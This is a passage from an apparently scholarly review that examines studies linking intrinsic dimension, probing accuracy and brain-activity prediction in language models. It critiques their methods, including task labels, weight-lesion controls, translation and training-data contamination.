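In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the probing on six models, including Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Accuracy again tended to be highest within the intrinsic-dimension peak, though they called their results "somewhat noisy".

They then used intrinsic dimension to compare sentence structures directly. One set of 50,000 sentences joined four clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting and …". A matching set used "that" instead, which nests each clause inside the one before. The two sets had similar intrinsic dimensions in the early layers, but from around the peak onwards the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension. With only two clauses, as in the coordination inversion task, the difference was small or absent.

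Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the predictions for nested sentences especially often. Unlike a probing score, this shows that the layers affect the model's output. Nesting may not be the only reason for the effect, because the nested sentences were also harder to predict. In Llama 3, their average surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) was 5.65, compared with 5.39 for the coordinated sentences. Part of this difference could come from the phrase "babbling that", which is unusual English.

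The coordination inversion task depends on sentences in which time, cause, contrast or a pronoun makes one order of the clauses more natural. Baroni and colleagues remark that swapping two coordinated clauses leaves the meaning "essentially unchanged". This is true of the blacksmith and politicians example, but if it were true of every sentence in the task, the clauses' meaning would give a probe almost no information about whether they had been swapped. A high score is therefore evidence about whether the model represents these links between clauses, not whether it represents coordination as a grammatical structure.

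### Intrinsic dimension and brain activity

The middle layers of language models usually predict human brain activity better than the last layers do. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Emily Cheng, Aditya Vaidya and Richard Antonello investigated why. Cheng and Antonello had already studied the question in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024).

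The 2026 study used two sets of recordings. In one, three people listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain. In the other, nine people listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its electrical activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG). For each layer of a model, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the activity at each location from that layer's vectors for the words heard. They scored the predictions by their correlation with measured activity on data not used for training.

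The table shows the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension and the layers that best predicted brain activity. The last two columns give the Spearman correlation, across a model's layers, between intrinsic dimension and the brain-prediction score.

| Model | Layers | Highest intrinsic dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG | Correlation, fMRI | Correlation, ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
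| OPT 125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| OPT 13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The layer that best predicted brain activity was between 40 and 70 per cent of the way through the model, whereas the last layer always predicted the next word best. This counts against an older explanation that models resemble the brain because both predict upcoming words, since the same layers should then be best at both tasks. Across all six language models, intrinsic dimension correlated with the brain-prediction score at 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. The correlations for surprisal, which would be strongly negative if the older explanation were right, were −0.63 and −0.31.

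These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and so are not independent observations. Any two curves that rise and fall once, with their peaks near the same layer, will correlate strongly. The training history of Pythia 6.9B provides some further support, since intrinsic dimension and the fMRI score correlated at 0.96 across its layers and training stages, and their peaks settled at almost the same layer. But many other properties of a model also improve during training.

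Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested whether a high intrinsic dimension is enough by itself to make a model resemble the brain. They gave each word random features, with no information about language, and increased the features' intrinsic dimension. The fMRI score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. They concluded that the models resemble the brain because of "rich meaning abstraction of the inputs", which also produces the high dimension.

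### Does bigram shift measure meaning?

The evidence that the middle layers of the language models represent meaning comes from SentEval. The researchers trained linear probes on last-token vectors for word content, sentence length and the three altered-sentence tasks. Accuracy on the altered-sentence tasks peaked near the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension, while accuracy on the other two tasks did not track intrinsic dimension. The researchers call the three tasks "higher-order" in the appendix and "semantic" in the figure that shows the results.

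This label is hard to defend for bigram shift, which Conneau and colleagues, *MLPs Compass* (2024) and Cheng's own earlier study all classed as syntactic. The label matters because the paper's conclusion is about meaning. A classifier can solve part of the task from word-pair counts alone, so a high score at a middle layer may mean only that the layer registers unusual word pairs.

Wang and colleagues found that linear probes can recover such information from Pythia 410M, one of the models in the brain study. The comparison with surprisal does not rule out this explanation, because it measures how well a layer predicts the next word. A layer that predicts the next word poorly can still encode how likely the previous words were.

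Semantic odd man out comes closer to testing meaning, but word co-occurrence information may be enough for a modest score. Coordination inversion best supports the claim because it depends more on regularities that extend beyond a few words.

I think the probing results show only that several kinds of odd sentence are easier to detect from the middle layers, which also predict brain activity well. They do not show that meaning, as opposed to syntax or word statistics, is responsible for the match with the brain. A useful check would be to compare each task's accuracy across layers separately with the brain-prediction scores, and to add a probe for word-pair probability. If that probe's accuracy peaked in the same layers, we could not tell from the location of the peak which kind of information matters.

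### Training a speech model on brain recordings

The study's fine-tuning experiment used a speech model, WavLM, instead of OPT or Pythia. The researchers trained it through its ninth layer to predict each person's fMRI recordings. Its predictions improved, and its intrinsic dimension and "semantic content" also increased.

Semantic content here means how accurately a linear regression can predict the GloVe vector of the word being spoken. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context, so the measure reflects how much the model encodes about individual words and their usual associations, not whether it combines them into the meaning of a sentence. The altered-sentence tasks test almost the opposite, since averages of context-free word vectors score at or near chance on them. The paper calls both "semantic", but they are different properties, so the fine-tuning result does not confirm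 the interpretation of the SentEval scores.

A comparison in the appendix also weakens the link between meaning and intrinsic dimension. Training the same layer to predict vectors from Llama 3 8B instead of brain recordings improved its brain predictions and measured semantic content, but did not increase its intrinsic dimension.

### Disabling part of a multilingual model

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, tested what happens when important weights stop working. They used six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. To find the important weights, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on novels in English, French or Chinese. The importance of a weight θ for a language was

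|θ| × Σ |∂L/∂θ|, summed over the training steps

where L is the model's loss when predicting that language. A weight scores highly if it is large and small changes to it strongly affect the loss. The researchers added up the scores for the three languages and set the top 1 per cent of weights to zero in each component of each layer.

After this lesion, the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by an average of 60 per cent. The fMRI data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Cui and colleagues also probed the models for sentence length, tree depth, top constituents and coordination inversion in all three languages, using the mean of the final layer's vectors and a probe with 128 hidden units. Accuracy fell on every task in every language, most on top constituents and coordination inversion. They concluded that the lesion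 selectively disrupts features tied to syntactic and hierarchical structure.

The word "selectively" is hard to justify because the lesion nearly destroyed the models' ability to process language. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas giving each of the model's roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability would yield a perplexity of only about 150,000. Accuracy also fell on sentence length, a surface task. The drops can't be compared directly across tasks either, because guessing scores about 50 per cent on coordination inversion but only 5 per cent on top constituents.

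Removing random weights would show how much of the decline comes from general damage to the model. Cui and colleagues report this control for the brain predictions but not for the probing tasks. They acknowledge that general damage could partly explain the loss in brain prediction, and suggest comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally. Without the same comparison on the probing tasks, one cannot say that the disabled weights are particularly important for clause order.

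Testing only the final layer also doesn't show where the information was lost. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), probes on Llama 3 8B often did better with vectors from 60 per cent of the way through the model than with the final ones. For example, accuracy on sentiment in Bulgarian store reviews was 58.9 per cent with the earlier vectors and 53.1 per cent with the final ones. Probing the middle layers of the damaged models would show whether those layers still encoded an inversion that was no longer easy to detect in the final layer.

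### Does translation preserve an inverted clause order?

Cui and colleagues made the French and Chinese datasets by translating the English ones. They recalculated labels that depend on the new wording, such as sentence length. The coordination inversion label cannot be recalculated because it records an edit to the English sentence, so it remains valid only if the translation keeps the altered clause order.

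A literal translation would usually preserve the inversion, since each clause can stay on its own side of the connective. But a translator aiming for natural prose might restore the original order or choose a different connective. A Chinese translation of "She left, and Lisa picked up her coat" may also omit the pronoun that reveals the inversion. And an odd English sentence might produce an awkward translation, giving the probe a new clue unrelated to clause order.

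Translations that restore the natural clause order would lower the highest achievable score, just as acceptable swaps would for bigram shift in Polish. If translation did this to 20 per cent of the inverted sentences, a careful reader could score at most 90 per cent. Cui and colleagues do not report checking the order of the translated clauses, which bilingual readers could do for a few hundred sentences.

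Such errors make the French and Chinese scores hard to compare with the English ones, but they cannot explain the lesion's effect. The intact and damaged models received the same translations, and the lesion also lowered accuracy on the English originals.

### Test sentences in the training data

Like BERT, these models may have been trained on many of the probing sentences. The sentences come from the Book Corpus, which Cheng and colleagues used as one of three substitutes for the models' training data. They also describe the training data for OPT, Pythia and OLMo as including books. Neither their study nor the later brain study reports searching the training data for the sentences.

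Any overlap between a model's training data and the probing sentences would matter most for the altered-sentence tasks, because only the intact sentences would have appeared in training. If a model's vectors differ between text it was trained on and new text, a probe could use that difference to predict the label without any information about grammar or meaning. The effect may be small, since a model does not necessarily retain a sentence it processed once among billions of others.

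The training data of Pythia and OLMo are public, so researchers could search them for the probing sentences and score any matches separately. They could also make new probing examples by altering sentences from novels published after a model was trained. Contamination should be less of a problem for the French and Chinese datasets, because the models are unlikely to have seen those translations.
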